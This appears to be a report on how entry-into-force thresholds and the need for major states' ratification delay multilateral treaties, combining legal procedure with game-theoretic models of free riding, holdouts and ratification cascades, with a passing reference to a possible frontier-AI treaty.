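# How entry-into-force thresholds and dependence on major states delay multilateral treaties

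## How a multilateral treaty becomes binding

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among more than two states that is binding under international law. States have used such treaties to ban weapons, cut pollution, set labour standards and found international courts. A treaty usually binds nobody on the day negotiators finish the text. Most treaties contain a clause that delays their legal effect until a certain number of states, or particular states, have ratified them, meaning formally consented to be bound. This condition is the entry-into-force threshold. Entry into force is the moment when the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it.

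The time between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force varies widely. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. They adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Both treaties required more than ratification by a set number of states, so a demanding entry-into-force clause cannot fully explain the difference. A binding agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would also need such a clause, and most of the evidence about its likely effects comes from older treaties.

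### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiation ends when the participating states adopt a text, which settles the wording. They may adopt it by consensus or by a vote. At an international conference, the default is a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Adoption does not oblige any state to join, so a government can vote for a treaty and never sign it.

The treaty then opens for signature. Under most multilateral treaties, a state that signs is only announcing that it intends to seek approval at home and consent later. Some treaties stay open for signature indefinitely, while others close on a set date. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, closed after a year. A state that misses the date can usually still accede, which means consenting in one step without signing. Ratification is the formal consent that follows signature. Accession and two variants called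 acceptance and approval have the same legal effect, so this report uses "ratification" for all four from here on.

After signing a treaty and before ratifying it, a state seeks domestic approval by whatever procedure its constitution requires. This approval is easily confused with ratification, partly because newspapers and politicians use the same word for both. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a guide for governments, warns against confusing the two. A vote in parliament does not establish the state's consent internationally. To do that, the government must deliver a document signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister to the treaty's depositary, who keeps the original treaty and counts the ratifications. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties. A government can therefore win its vote at home and still withhold the document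 needed for ratification.

Once enough of these documents have arrived to meet the threshold, a waiting period normally begins. The United Nations drafting manual *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) gives its length as thirty days to twelve months. During this period, governments can pass or activate the laws they need, and the depositary can notify everyone that the treaty will enter into force. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea has a twelve-month waiting period, but thirty to ninety days is common, so the wait accounts for very little of a decade-long delay.

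When the period ends, the treaty enters into force only for the states that have ratified it. Each state that joins later becomes bound individually, usually after a similar short wait. If withdrawals later reduce the number of parties below the original threshold, the treaty stays in force unless its text provides otherwise. One exception is the 1948 Genocide Convention, which would lapse if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties.

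### Signatories, contracting states and parties

These steps leave states in three legal positions. A signatory has signed but not ratified. A contracting state has ratified, whether or not the treaty is in force. A party has ratified a treaty that is in force for it, and only a party is fully bound by the treaty.

The last two definitions come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the general rules about treaties. The convention's own history shows how long the gap between ratification and entry into force can be. The title page of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the British government's printing of the text, states that the United Kingdom deposited its ratification on 25 June 1971 and that the convention entered into force on 27 January 1980. The convention bound no state during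 the eight and a half years between those dates, even though Britain had already consented to it.

In the meantime, Article 18 of the Convention requires a state to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, which is much less than complying with it. Suppose some states sign a treaty to return looted works of art. A signatory could still keep the looted paintings in its museums, but burning them would defeat the treaty's purpose because nothing would be left to return. Most cases are less clear than this, and Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, describe the interim obligation as relatively vague and the article as one of the most opaque in the Convention.

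The duty also ends for a signatory once it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States and Israel did in notices about the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. For a state that has already ratified, the duty holds only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and Article 18 gives no number of years. On the wording alone, the result is odd when a treaty is stuck for decades, because states that ratified may be able to argue that the duty has lapsed, while those that only signed remain under it until they announce that they are staying out. Article 18 is a poor substitute for a treaty in force because it might restrain a signatory from undermining the treaty but does not require any state to carry it out.

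### Why approval at home takes time

Governments sign treaties subject to ratification so that they can seek domestic approval before being bound. Many also need new legislation before they can comply, and a careful government passes it before depositing its ratification, because a party to a treaty cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. As the United Nations notes in its guide, a state that has signed generally faces no deadline for ratifying, so a government with other priorities can leave a treaty unratified without ever rejecting it.

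The United States has one of the more demanding procedures. Under Article II of its Constitution the president makes treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present must agree. The president sends the signed treaty over, and the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee normally considers it first. If all hundred senators vote, approval takes sixty-seven of them and thirty-four can block it. One party rarely holds sixty-seven seats, so a president nearly always needs votes from the opposition. Nor does anything oblige the committee or the full Senate to act by a certain date. Even a successful vote only clears the way, since the president must still ratify, and may decline to. (Presidents often avoid the procedure altogether through executive agreements, one of several legal devices for shortening the wait.)

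The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has itself been held up in the United States, which signed it in 1970. President Nixon sent it to the Senate in 1971, but the Senate has not given its consent.

### The treaty sets its own terms

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text specifies or its negotiators agree. International law therefore imposes no minimum number of ratifications, and negotiators bargain over the threshold as they do over any other clause.

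If they make no such choice, the treaty enters into force by default once all the negotiating states, meaning those that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, have consented to it. This can be reasonable for a pact among a few neighbours. The six founders of the European Economic Community deliberately required unanimity in their 1957 treaty. At a conference of 150 governments, the default would give each of them a veto, perhaps including some that had voted against the text. The United Nations manual reports that the default had never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve.

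A treaty's clause on entry into force has to operate before the treaty itself has legal force. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties therefore makes the procedural clauses (on consent, entry into force, reservations and the depositary's work) apply from the moment of adoption. This does not extend to the clause on amendments. According to the United Nations guide, states cannot use a treaty's own amendment procedure before the treaty is in force. Negotiators who discover that they set the threshold too high cannot lower it that way and have to negotiate a further agreement, as states did in 1994 to deal with the contested seabed-mining part of the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

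### Three kinds of threshold

A count threshold is met when a set number of states ratify the treaty, regardless of which states they are. The 2003 Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification was deposited. The Rome Statute required sixty ratifications.

Some treaties need very few ratifications to enter into force. Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, ordinarily do so twelve months after the second ratification. The ILO's *Drafting practice* explains that the committee preparing a convention starts from standard final clauses and usually keeps their default numbers unless a technical committee instructs it otherwise. Some maritime labour conventions since 1936 have departed from the usual terms on entry into force. Two ratifications were also enough for the 1956 Supplementary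 Convention on the Abolition of Slavery. Such a low threshold hardly delays a treaty, but the fact that the treaty is in force is then little indication of how much of the world it covers.

A weighted threshold also requires the ratifying states to account for a set share of some total. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for "at least 55 per cent of the total carbon dioxide emissions for 1990" of that group. Other treaties have weighted states by their trade in copper or jute, or by the food aid they had promised. The 2001 International Cocoa Agreement required both at least five exporting countries that together made up 80 per cent of listed exports and importing countries that made up 60 per cent of imports.

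Weighted thresholds are harder to apply than simple counts of ratifications because someone has to supply the figures. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by states representing two-thirds of estimated global consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986, but its drafters never defined that estimate. The Secretary-General announced entry into force only after information from the parties confirmed that the ratifications exceeded the required share. Kyoto's drafters avoided this problem by using the emissions that governments had reported by the day of adoption as the baseline.

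A named-state threshold requires ratification by particular states. The test ban treaty takes effect 180 days after "deposit of the instruments of ratification by all States listed in Annex 2", which lists forty-four. Sometimes only one of the required states is specified. The statutes of an international biotechnology centre, drawn up in 1983, required ratification by twenty-four states, including the centre's host. Similarly, amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by two-thirds of the members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council".

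According to the United Nations manual, the stricter thresholds serve to bring in from the outset the states with the largest interest in the subject, the main funders, or those without which the treaty could not work. The manual adds that such conditions normally delay entry into force. This is a practitioner's remark rather than a measurement, though it comes from the office that counts the ratifications. The history of cocoa agreements supports it. Of the six that governments had concluded since 1972, the manual lists five that never definitively entered into force, and commodity agreements of this type have often had to operate provisionally instead.

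One country's domestic procedure can also hold up a treaty for every state if the entry-into-force threshold names that country. If the treaty requires US ratification, for example, thirty-four senators can keep it from binding anyone. A treaty that needs only a certain number of ratifications can still enter into force among other states while it is stalled in the US Senate.

### Three kinds of delay

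People who complain that a treaty "took twenty years" may mean any of three waits, which have different causes. The Vienna Convention went through all three.

Part of the delay comes before a treaty's text exists. The UN's International Law Commission took up the law of treaties in 1949, the General Assembly called a conference in December 1966, and the conference adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 22 May 1969 after two sessions. Disagreement about content explains much of this kind of delay, which an entry-into-force clause cannot directly shorten.

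Another delay can occur between adoption and entry into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed only thirty-five ratifications but still took ten years and eight months to enter into force.

The last wait runs from entry into force until the major states join. A major state is one whose absence would remove much of a treaty's effect, because of its share of the regulated activity or its power over other states. The United States has still not joined the Vienna Convention, which entered into force in January 1980. Its absence may matter less than it would for other treaties, because much of the Convention restates customary law that binds states anyway. When a treaty limits emissions or weapons, a missing major state can leave the parties harmed by a problem that they cannot solve among themselves.

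The rest of this report covers the second and third of these delays, the wait for entry into force and the wait for the major states. Studying either one alone can mislead, because the choice of threshold shifts time from one to the other. A low ratification threshold brings a treaty into force quickly but lets the major states join later or not at all. A weighted or named-state threshold keeps the treaty from taking effect for anyone until those states have ratified, so much of the waiting happens before entry into force. A treaty that entered into force within a year has therefore not necessarily done better than one that took eight years.

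## Formal models of why states adopt thresholds

An entry-into-force threshold can leave willing states with no treaty, so it is not obvious why governments keep agreeing to thresholds. Economists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to look for the reason. Most of their models concern cross-border pollution, because a clean atmosphere is a public good, which every state enjoys even if it did nothing to provide it. Each state therefore has a reason to free ride, which means benefiting from others' compliance without accepting the obligations.

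In a simple model, ten identical states can each cut their emissions. Each cut costs the state making it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including that one. A cut is therefore worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the state making it, so no state cuts on its own. If all ten cut, each would receive 10 at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

A treaty with no threshold can get some of these states to cut. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analysed games with this structure in which states first choose whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut, based on what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders decide separately. With three members, cutting would bring each of them 3 and cost each 3.5, so they would not cut. With four, each would net 0.5, so they would. Each outsider then gets 4 without cutting and would net only 1.5 by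 joining, so no fifth state joins. None of the four wants to leave either, because the other three would then stop cutting. The treaty therefore settles at four members and six outsiders.

Barrett's general result is that the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is the cost of complying and d is what a member gains from each state that complies. This number is often small. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, observes that the standard model helps explain why states find cooperation hard but cannot explain treaties with very high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol. Thresholds are one of the features economists have added to the model to try to explain such treaties.

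### How a threshold changes the choice

Suppose the treaty binds nobody until all ten states have ratified it. A state that refuses can no longer benefit from the other nine states' cuts, because its refusal prevents them. It gets a payoff of 6.5 if it ratifies and nothing if it refuses, so it ratifies. The threshold makes every state pivotal, meaning that each state's ratification decides whether the treaty takes effect.

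The threshold also assures a state that it will not be bound alone. If a treaty fixed the cuts in its text and took effect with the first ratification, the first state to ratify would lose 2.5 until others followed, and they might never follow. Under a threshold of four or more, a state that ratifies loses nothing until there are enough parties to make compliance worthwhile. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents thresholds as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. This assurance is enough for a state that would like to join but distrusts the others. It does not sway a state that would rather free ride, which will ratify only if it is pivotal.

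With lower thresholds, some states join and others free ride. The table gives the payoffs for the ten states when exactly enough of them ratify to meet the threshold.

| Threshold | Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| Seven | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| Nine | 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| Ten | 10 | 6.5 | (no outsiders) | 65 |

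With a threshold of seven, each member is still pivotal and would lose 3.5 by leaving. But three states can stay outside and collect 7 each, twice what a member nets, and all ten would like to be among those three. If four hold out, the treaty fails and everyone gets nothing. There are 120 ways to pick seven states from ten, and the model gives no reason to expect one group rather than another. Barrett describes the choice between joining and staying out as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the others to give way but all of them lose if nobody does. A state may well wait to see who ratifies first.

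### Why states settle for fewer than everyone

A threshold of ten gives the largest total. Identical states that did not know which of them would end up outside would all choose it, since it gives them 6.5 on average, compared with 4.55 for a threshold of seven. Yet *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz 2006) notes that most real thresholds fall well short of full participation. The Rome Statute, for instance, required sixty ratifications, less than half the number of its signatories (139). The example must therefore leave out something that leads states to choose lower thresholds.

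In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model states as choosing the threshold themselves. In the game set out in their 2003 working paper, states first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally set their policies, such as how far to cut. They show that the outcome can be a treaty among only some of the states, with the threshold keeping those members from leaving. Kohnz reports that they also derive conditions under which every state agrees to require full participation.

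Their result helps explain why a state with no intention of signing would accept a threshold at all. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 4 without a threshold and 7 with a threshold of seven, because the clause keeps three more states in the treaty. A state that might end up as one of the seven would be less keen, since a member nets only 3.5. At a threshold of eight, however, members net 4.5, which is more than even outsiders get without a threshold, so every state gains from the clause whether or not it joins.

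When states differ, some can secure a threshold that lets them stay out of the treaty. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, modelled states that differ, negotiate the threshold and then decide whether to join. Full participation would be efficient in their model, but they found equilibria in which at least one state uses its bargaining power to get a threshold that lets it free ride. If one of the ten states could insist on a threshold of nine and on staying out, it would get 9 instead of the 6.5 it would get if all ten joined. The other nine would net 5.5 each, which is still more than either a member or an outsider gets from the four-state treaty, so they have reason to accept.

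This result applies to major states, which tend to have bargaining power and could use it to press for a threshold based on the number of ratifying states rather than one that requires particular states to ratify. Weaker states should want thresholds that leave few states free to stay out. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports a survey of climate negotiators in which delegates from small countries with little bargaining power did lean towards large minimum memberships.

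Uncertainty is another reason for a lower threshold, even when no state is stronger than the rest. Some states may face costs that their partners cannot observe, and if the treaty requires every state to ratify, any one of them can block it. *Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) models states that each know their own benefits from acting but not those of the others, and that all decide on ratification at the same time. Only states whose benefits exceed a critical level ratify. In the model, the best threshold was fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and a large number of states might even improve a treaty's prospects. Kohnz, describing the paper's simulations, adds that the best threshold, as a share of all states, hardly changes with the number of states or the costs, but does change with the distribution of benefits, meaning how many states gain a lot and how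 many gain little. Negotiators probably know less about this distribution than about anything else in the model.

The trade-off is easier to see in Kohnz's own model, which has only two kinds of state. To apply it to the ten states, suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of being willing, with the costs and benefits used so far, and a 10 per cent chance of facing costs so high that it will never ratify. No state knows which kind the others are. With a threshold of ten, the treaty takes effect only if all ten are willing, which happens 35 per cent of the time.

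With a threshold of eight, the treaty would take effect much more often if every willing state ratified, because at least eight states will be willing 93 per cent of the time. But a willing state that expects the others to ratify does better on average by refusing. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least eight of its nine partners will ratify without it, in which case joining leaves it 2.5 worse off. The chance that its own ratification is decisive is only 17 per cent, and in that case it gains 4.5. The other willing states face the same choice, so they cannot be relied on to ratify. At a threshold of nine, the chance of being decisive rises to 39 per cent, which is enough to make ratifying worthwhile. The treaty then takes effect 74 per cent of the time, and the expected total gain is about 45, against 23 with a threshold of ten.

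Kohnz proves that when some states will never ratify, the best threshold is the lowest one at which the willing states still want to ratify. When even the states with the highest costs would prefer a treaty that every state joins to no treaty, the best threshold is normally ratification by every state. Even with the best threshold, a treaty can be unlikely to enter into force. In one of Kohnz's examples, seven states each have an even chance of being willing to ratify, and the best threshold is six (assuming that states do not choose at random). The chance that at least six will be willing is only one in sixteen.

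Harstad's *Flexible Integration* (2006) models states that differ from one another, under uncertainty about costs and benefits. Harstad regards requiring everyone to cooperate as an extreme remedy for free riding, and argues that a combination of mandatory and minimum participation rules is generally better. States may find it hard to agree on such rules. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, note that if these differing states choose their threshold by majority vote, there may be no option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, so the voting need not produce a stable choice.

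### Would seven states abandon a treaty meant for ten?

The pivotal effect depends on the assumption that if ratifications fall short, the states that did ratify will do nothing. Barrett doubts this, because diplomats can meet again and negotiate another treaty.

If seven of the ten states ratify and three refuse, the treaty misses its threshold of ten, and the seven get nothing if they stick to the text. They would each net 3.5 by making a new treaty among themselves with the same cuts. The three holdouts can foresee this. As outsiders to the new treaty they would get 7 each, more than the 6.5 they would net by ratifying the original, so the threshold does not deter them from refusing.

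Under Barrett's condition, a threshold requiring all N states is believable only if N is no larger than (c + d)/d. Otherwise, the other N − 1 states would gain by carrying on without the last one. If c is 3.5 and d is 1, the limit is 4.5. A treaty for four states meets the condition because three would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, but a treaty for ten fails it because nine would gain 5.5 each.

A credible threat to abandon the treaty if any state leaves can keep all ten states in only if complying costs each of them at least 9. At a cost of 9.2, the nine remaining states would each lose 0.2 by continuing after one left, so they would stop. But with costs that high, even full participation nets each state only 0.8. In Barrett's model generally, states can credibly threaten to abandon a treaty only when they have little to lose by abandoning it. In one of his illustrations, a treaty can hold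 150 states, but complying costs each state 149 and brings it 150, a net gain of 1.

Barrett found that, for payoffs like the ones used here, the same limit holds even when states meet year after year and can punish a free rider later. To punish a defector, the other nine must stop cutting while it cuts alone to make amends. They would receive 1 each during that time, whereas they would net 6.5 each if they forgave it at once.

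Barrett also observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their threshold required. If the threshold kept members in, membership should stop at that number, because the next state would gain by staying out. He suggests that in most treaties the threshold may therefore coordinate states rather than deter free riders. The kind of assurance described earlier fits this pattern, and it does not require anyone to believe that seven states would withdraw.

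The threat may still be credible in some cases, however. Barrett assumes that the seven would hold together once the larger treaty had failed, but they might not. Each would get 6 instead of 3.5 by leaving the other six to cut, and without a believable threshold the group would shrink towards four. Kohnz similarly defends the assumption that nothing follows a failed treaty by arguing that coalitions formed without a threshold are so small that the result is close to no cooperation. A state that refuses to join the ten gains only if at least seven others go ahead without it, since an outsider to a six-state treaty gets 6, less than the 6.5 it would get by joining the ten. So a threshold of ten could work even if states expect another treaty to follow a failure, as long as they expect it to be small. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*,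 examine a rule with an explicit fallback, under which states try for full participation first and accept partial participation if that fails.

The seven states in the example might also prefer to stop if outsiders could undo their work. If extra emissions by the three outsiders wiped out more than half of the seven's benefit, the seven would lose by going ahead, so their threat to stop would be believable. Major states are the most able to cause that much damage. Barrett raises this problem for the Montreal Protocol, since production of the banned chemicals could have moved to states outside the treaty. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions, not the threshold, with deterring free riding.

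### What the models leave out

These models show what would follow if governments weighed costs and benefits as assumed. They cannot show that governments do so, and nobody can look up the real values that 3.5 and 1 represent. As Wangler and colleagues point out, most of the models also treat each government as a single actor that represents the national interest. A treaty that would benefit the United States can still fail because thirty-four senators see no personal benefit in it. Being pivotal also has little effect on a country's decision if its legislators are not considering whether the treaty will enter into force.

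Most of the models also treat signing and ratifying as one step. Thoron (2006), in *Sign, then Ratify*, separates them and concludes that the threshold has no effect on ratification, because a state that means to stay out always does better by not signing than by signing and then not ratifying. In Thoron's model, the threshold matters during negotiation, when a leading group of states can use it to signal commitment and so draw others into signing. The model seems to require governments to know when they sign whether they will ratify, but the United States signed the Vienna Convention and has long left it unratified, which suggests that some governments do not know.

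The largest omission in most of these models is the timing of ratification. All states decide at once, and the treaty then either takes effect or fails for good. Such a model may help explain why negotiators chose a threshold of thirty-five, but not why states took ten years to reach it, because it leaves out governments that plan to ratify after the next election or are waiting to see what their neighbours do.

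Some models let states choose in turn. Barrett notes that the first states to choose would then stay out and leave the last ones to join. In the ten-state example, the first six would decline and the last four would join. Kohnz found that when some states will never ratify, deciding in turn lowers the expected total gain, because a willing state that sees what others have done may learn that it can safely hold back. Ratification in Kohnz's sequential model also stops once the threshold is reached, which does not fit Barrett's observation that most treaties go on to gain more parties. Both models specify the order of moves but not the time between them, so a state that holds back loses nothing from the delay itself.

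## Formal models of waiting, holding out and cascades

A treaty that needs every state on a list can stall even if each of them is very likely to ratify. Suppose each state ratifies with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that all n of them ratify is then pⁿ. If p is 0.95, that chance is 60 per cent for ten states but only about 10 per cent for forty-four, the number on the test ban treaty's list. For the chance with forty-four states to reach 50 per cent, p would have to be 0.984.

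Independent decisions can also produce a long wait. Suppose every state takes five years on average to ratify and has the same chance of ratifying each month until it does. A treaty that needs ten named states would wait 14.6 years on average, and one that needs forty-four would wait nearly twenty-two, because each has to wait for its slowest state. If the treaty instead needed any ten of those forty-four, it would have them in about fifteen months. The states' speeds differ only by chance here, so a long delay under a named-state threshold is not in itself evidence of bargaining or free riding.

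Governments watch one another, however, and a treaty's chance of entering into force can depend heavily on whether one state's ratification makes the next more or less likely. If all forty-four states simply copied one leader, the treaty would have the same 95 per cent chance as that leader's ratification. If ratification by some states made refusal by others more likely, the chance could fall to zero, even with each state still 95 per cent likely to ratify.

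### Two willing states and one missing ratification

Ratifications normally stay with the depositary, so a treaty that is one ratification short this year may get the last one next year or in ten years. The remaining states therefore have to decide when to ratify as well as whether to, and most of the earlier models leave out the decision about timing.

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) sets out the classic model of this choice, in which any one member of a group could provide something they all want. Members have different costs of providing it, and each knows only its own. A simpler version, in which everyone knows all the costs, is enough to produce long delays.

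Suppose a treaty needs one more ratification to enter into force, and either of two states could supply it. Once in force, the treaty is worth V to each state. The state that ratifies loses c, while the other gets the benefit without losing anything. Since c is less than V, either state would rather ratify than have no treaty. Both discount the future at a yearly rate r, so if r is 0.05, a gain one year away is worth about 5 per cent less than the same gain today.

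A state that holds back postpones a net gain of V − c, which costs it r(V − c) for each year of delay. In return, it has a chance of saving c if the other state ratifies first. Let h be the rate at which the other state moves, so that an h of 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance in a year. Holding back then saves hc a year on average. If hc were larger than the cost of delay, the state would go on waiting, and if it were smaller, the state would ratify at once. Both states can remain undecided only if the two amounts are equal:

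hc = r(V − c), and therefore h = r(V − c)/c.

Each state ratifies at rate h, so the missing ratification arrives at rate 2h and the expected delay is 1/(2h). With V = 20, c = 10 and r = 0.05, h is 0.05 and the expected delay is ten years, although both states want the treaty throughout. The chance that they are still waiting is 37 per cent after ten years and 14 per cent after twenty. If one of them ratified on the first day, their combined gain would be 30, but waiting reduces its present value to 20 on average.

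Lowering the cost c from 10 to 2 cuts the expected wait to just over a year. More patient states wait longer, and halving the discount rate doubles the delay to twenty years. The delay also grows with the number of states that could supply the missing ratification, because each can hope that another will do it. With ten such states, the expected delay is eighteen years. *Let George Do It* describes a similar problem in the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985. One volunteer is enough for a group of any size, but in a larger group each member may be more willing to leave the job to someone else.

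The waits add up when more than one ratification is missing. Suppose a treaty needs two more ratifications, three states could provide them, and ratifying places no burden on any of them until the treaty takes effect. The first ratification then takes 6.7 years on average, and the second takes another ten. The first state to ratify must wait for the second ratification, which is a further reason not to go first.

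These figures assume that neither state has an obvious reason to ratify first. The model has other solutions, in which both states expect a particular one to give way and that state ratifies immediately. It might be the host government or a state with plainly lower costs. The model therefore shows that two willing states can wait for a decade, but not that they usually will. It also assumes that neither state benefits from the delay itself. A state that gains from remaining unbound would wait longer.

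### Holding out for better terms

The same equation applies to a dispute over terms. Suppose the treaty needs both states, so neither can free ride, but each prefers its own version of the text. A state values its own version at V and the other's at V − c, so it loses c by accepting the other side's terms. A state that holds out again postpones V − c for a chance of gaining the extra c. With the earlier numbers, the expected delay is still ten years.

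In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) used a model of this kind to show that expecting to deal with each other for a long time can make it harder for states to reach an agreement, even though it helps them keep one. Many scholars had argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because a state that cheats today can expect retaliation later. In Fearon's model, two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, then carry out the chosen deal, with each able to cheat for a while before the other notices. The threat of retaliation helps in the second phase. In the first, however, better terms are worth more if they will last for decades, and a year's delay is a small loss by comparison, so both states have more reason to hold out.

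In one of Fearon's examples, the better terms are worth 20 per cent more than the worse ones, and both governments discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest version of the game, they have a 63 per cent chance of settling within a year, and the average delay is one year. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the same formula gives an average delay of ten years.

The effect has the same direction when each state is unsure how much the other would lose without a deal. A state then holds out partly to show that it can tolerate the delay. Fearon puts the average delay in this version at about 1/r, or twenty years at a discount rate of 5 per cent. This figure looks too high, because it is roughly how long the more stubborn state would have held out. The standoff ends when the first state gives way, which happens after about 0.3/r on average, or six years, under the strategy Fearon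 derives.

Governments have little reason to fight over the wording of a treaty that nobody expects to be enforceable. They may quickly sign something vague, or not bother to negotiate. Fearon concludes that the more enforceable states expect an agreement to be, the harder it may be for them to agree on it.

World trade talks provide some support for Fearon's theory. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round two decades later, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Fearon also contrasts border settlements, which are meant to last indefinitely and often take years to reach, with joint interventions in currency markets, which governments arrange quickly. The contrast fits the theory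 but is weak evidence for it, since borders differ from exchange rates in many other ways. Fearon acknowledges that a proper test would require measuring how heavily leaders discount the future, which is difficult. He also acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics slow negotiations.

These examples concern agreement on a text, so they do not apply directly to ratification. Before adoption, states can often compromise on the terms. Fearon notes that bargaining models typically predict immediate agreement when each side can make any offer and knows what each deal is worth to the other. After adoption the text is fixed, so a government faces something closer to the model's all-or-nothing choice. Some room for compromise remains, because the government can still ask for money, a favourable interpretation or gentler implementing rules.

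### States that cannot be replaced

A pivotal state has no reason to free ride, but it can demand something in return for ratifying. Suppose nine states have ratified the earlier treaty, which requires all ten and gives each a net gain of 6.5. The tenth ratification is then worth 58.5 to the nine together and 6.5 to the tenth state. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the nine together lose about 2.9 from a year's delay, and the tenth loses about 0.3. The tenth state can therefore hold out, and the others might do well to offer it money, an exemption or a favour on an unrelated matter.

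Whichever state ratifies last has this advantage. If all ten must ratify, each would prefer the other nine to go first, because ratifying early gives up leverage. A unanimity rule can therefore stop states from free riding but still leave them waiting for one another, as some states on the test ban treaty's list have done. Under a named-state threshold, a minor state on the list can hold up the treaty as effectively as a major one.

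A count threshold weakens this leverage because another state can take the holdout's place. Fearon notes that the risk of exclusion acts much like a higher discount rate. In the two-state example, an extra 10 per cent a year from this risk would cut the expected delay from ten years to a little over three. During negotiations on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the way for the single market, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled.

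The threat to go ahead without a state works badly if that state's absence would make the treaty pointless. A major state can therefore still demand concessions under a count threshold. It cannot stop the treaty from entering into force among the others, but they may have to offer concessions to get it to join afterwards.

### When one ratification leads to another

In a cascade, one state's ratification gives others a reason to ratify, whereas in the free-riding version of the waiting game it removes that reason. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gives the standard account of how cascades start and stop. In this account, each person joins once a certain number of others have. Granovetter calls this number the person's threshold, but "joining point" is less confusing here because "threshold" also refers to a treaty's requirement for entry into force.

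Suppose ten states have joining points of 0 through 9, meaning that the first needs no earlier ratifications, the second needs one, and so on. The first state ratifies, which is enough for the second, and those two are enough for the third, until all ten have joined. If the state with a joining point of 1 is missing, only the first state ratifies, because the next most willing state needs two earlier ratifications.

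In Granovetter's example, a hundred people are deciding whether to riot. Their joining points, meaning the number of others who must riot before they will, run from 0 to 99, so each person who joins prompts the next and everyone riots. If someone with a joining point of 2 replaces the person with a joining point of 1, only one person riots, even though the crowd's average willingness has hardly changed. Small changes can also have large effects when joining points follow a bell curve. With an average of 25, slightly more variation among people can raise the final number of rioters from about six to nearly a hundred.

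Two treaties with similar support could therefore have very different histories. Granovetter also considers crowds of a hundred drawn at random from a large population in which every joining point from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. In more than half of these crowds, at most one person riots. Likewise, a treaty's success or failure doesn't show whether most governments were keen on it or disliked it.

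An entry-into-force threshold can sometimes bridge the gap. Suppose ten states have joining points of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and the treaty binds nobody until three have ratified. The two states that want two partners can now ratify without waiting, because the treaty cannot bind them with fewer. Together with the state that needs no partners, they make three, and the rest follow. This assurance effect, described earlier, does little for a government that watches others to judge whether the treaty is respectable, because that government wants to see actual ratifications first.

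Respectability is central to *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998), which describes how a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads among states. Campaigners first persuade some governments, which adopt the norm largely for domestic reasons. After a tipping point, a "norm cascade" begins, in which governments join because of international pressure and concern for their standing, even when few people at home are asking for it. Eventually most states take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. They also argue that some states matter more than others, and call a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it.

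The third is a rule of thumb from past cases, and tipping points are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Critical states resemble major states, but a cascade can happen without major states' support. Margarita Petrova found that the 1997 treaty banning landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions both set off rapid cascades despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. She argues that a norm can even take off because great powers oppose it. Those cascades brought in many governments and stigmatised the weapons, but they did not secure the consent of the states with the largest arsenals.

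### Waiting in order to learn

A state may also delay for reasons unrelated to other states' ratifications. If joining is hard to reverse and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has value.

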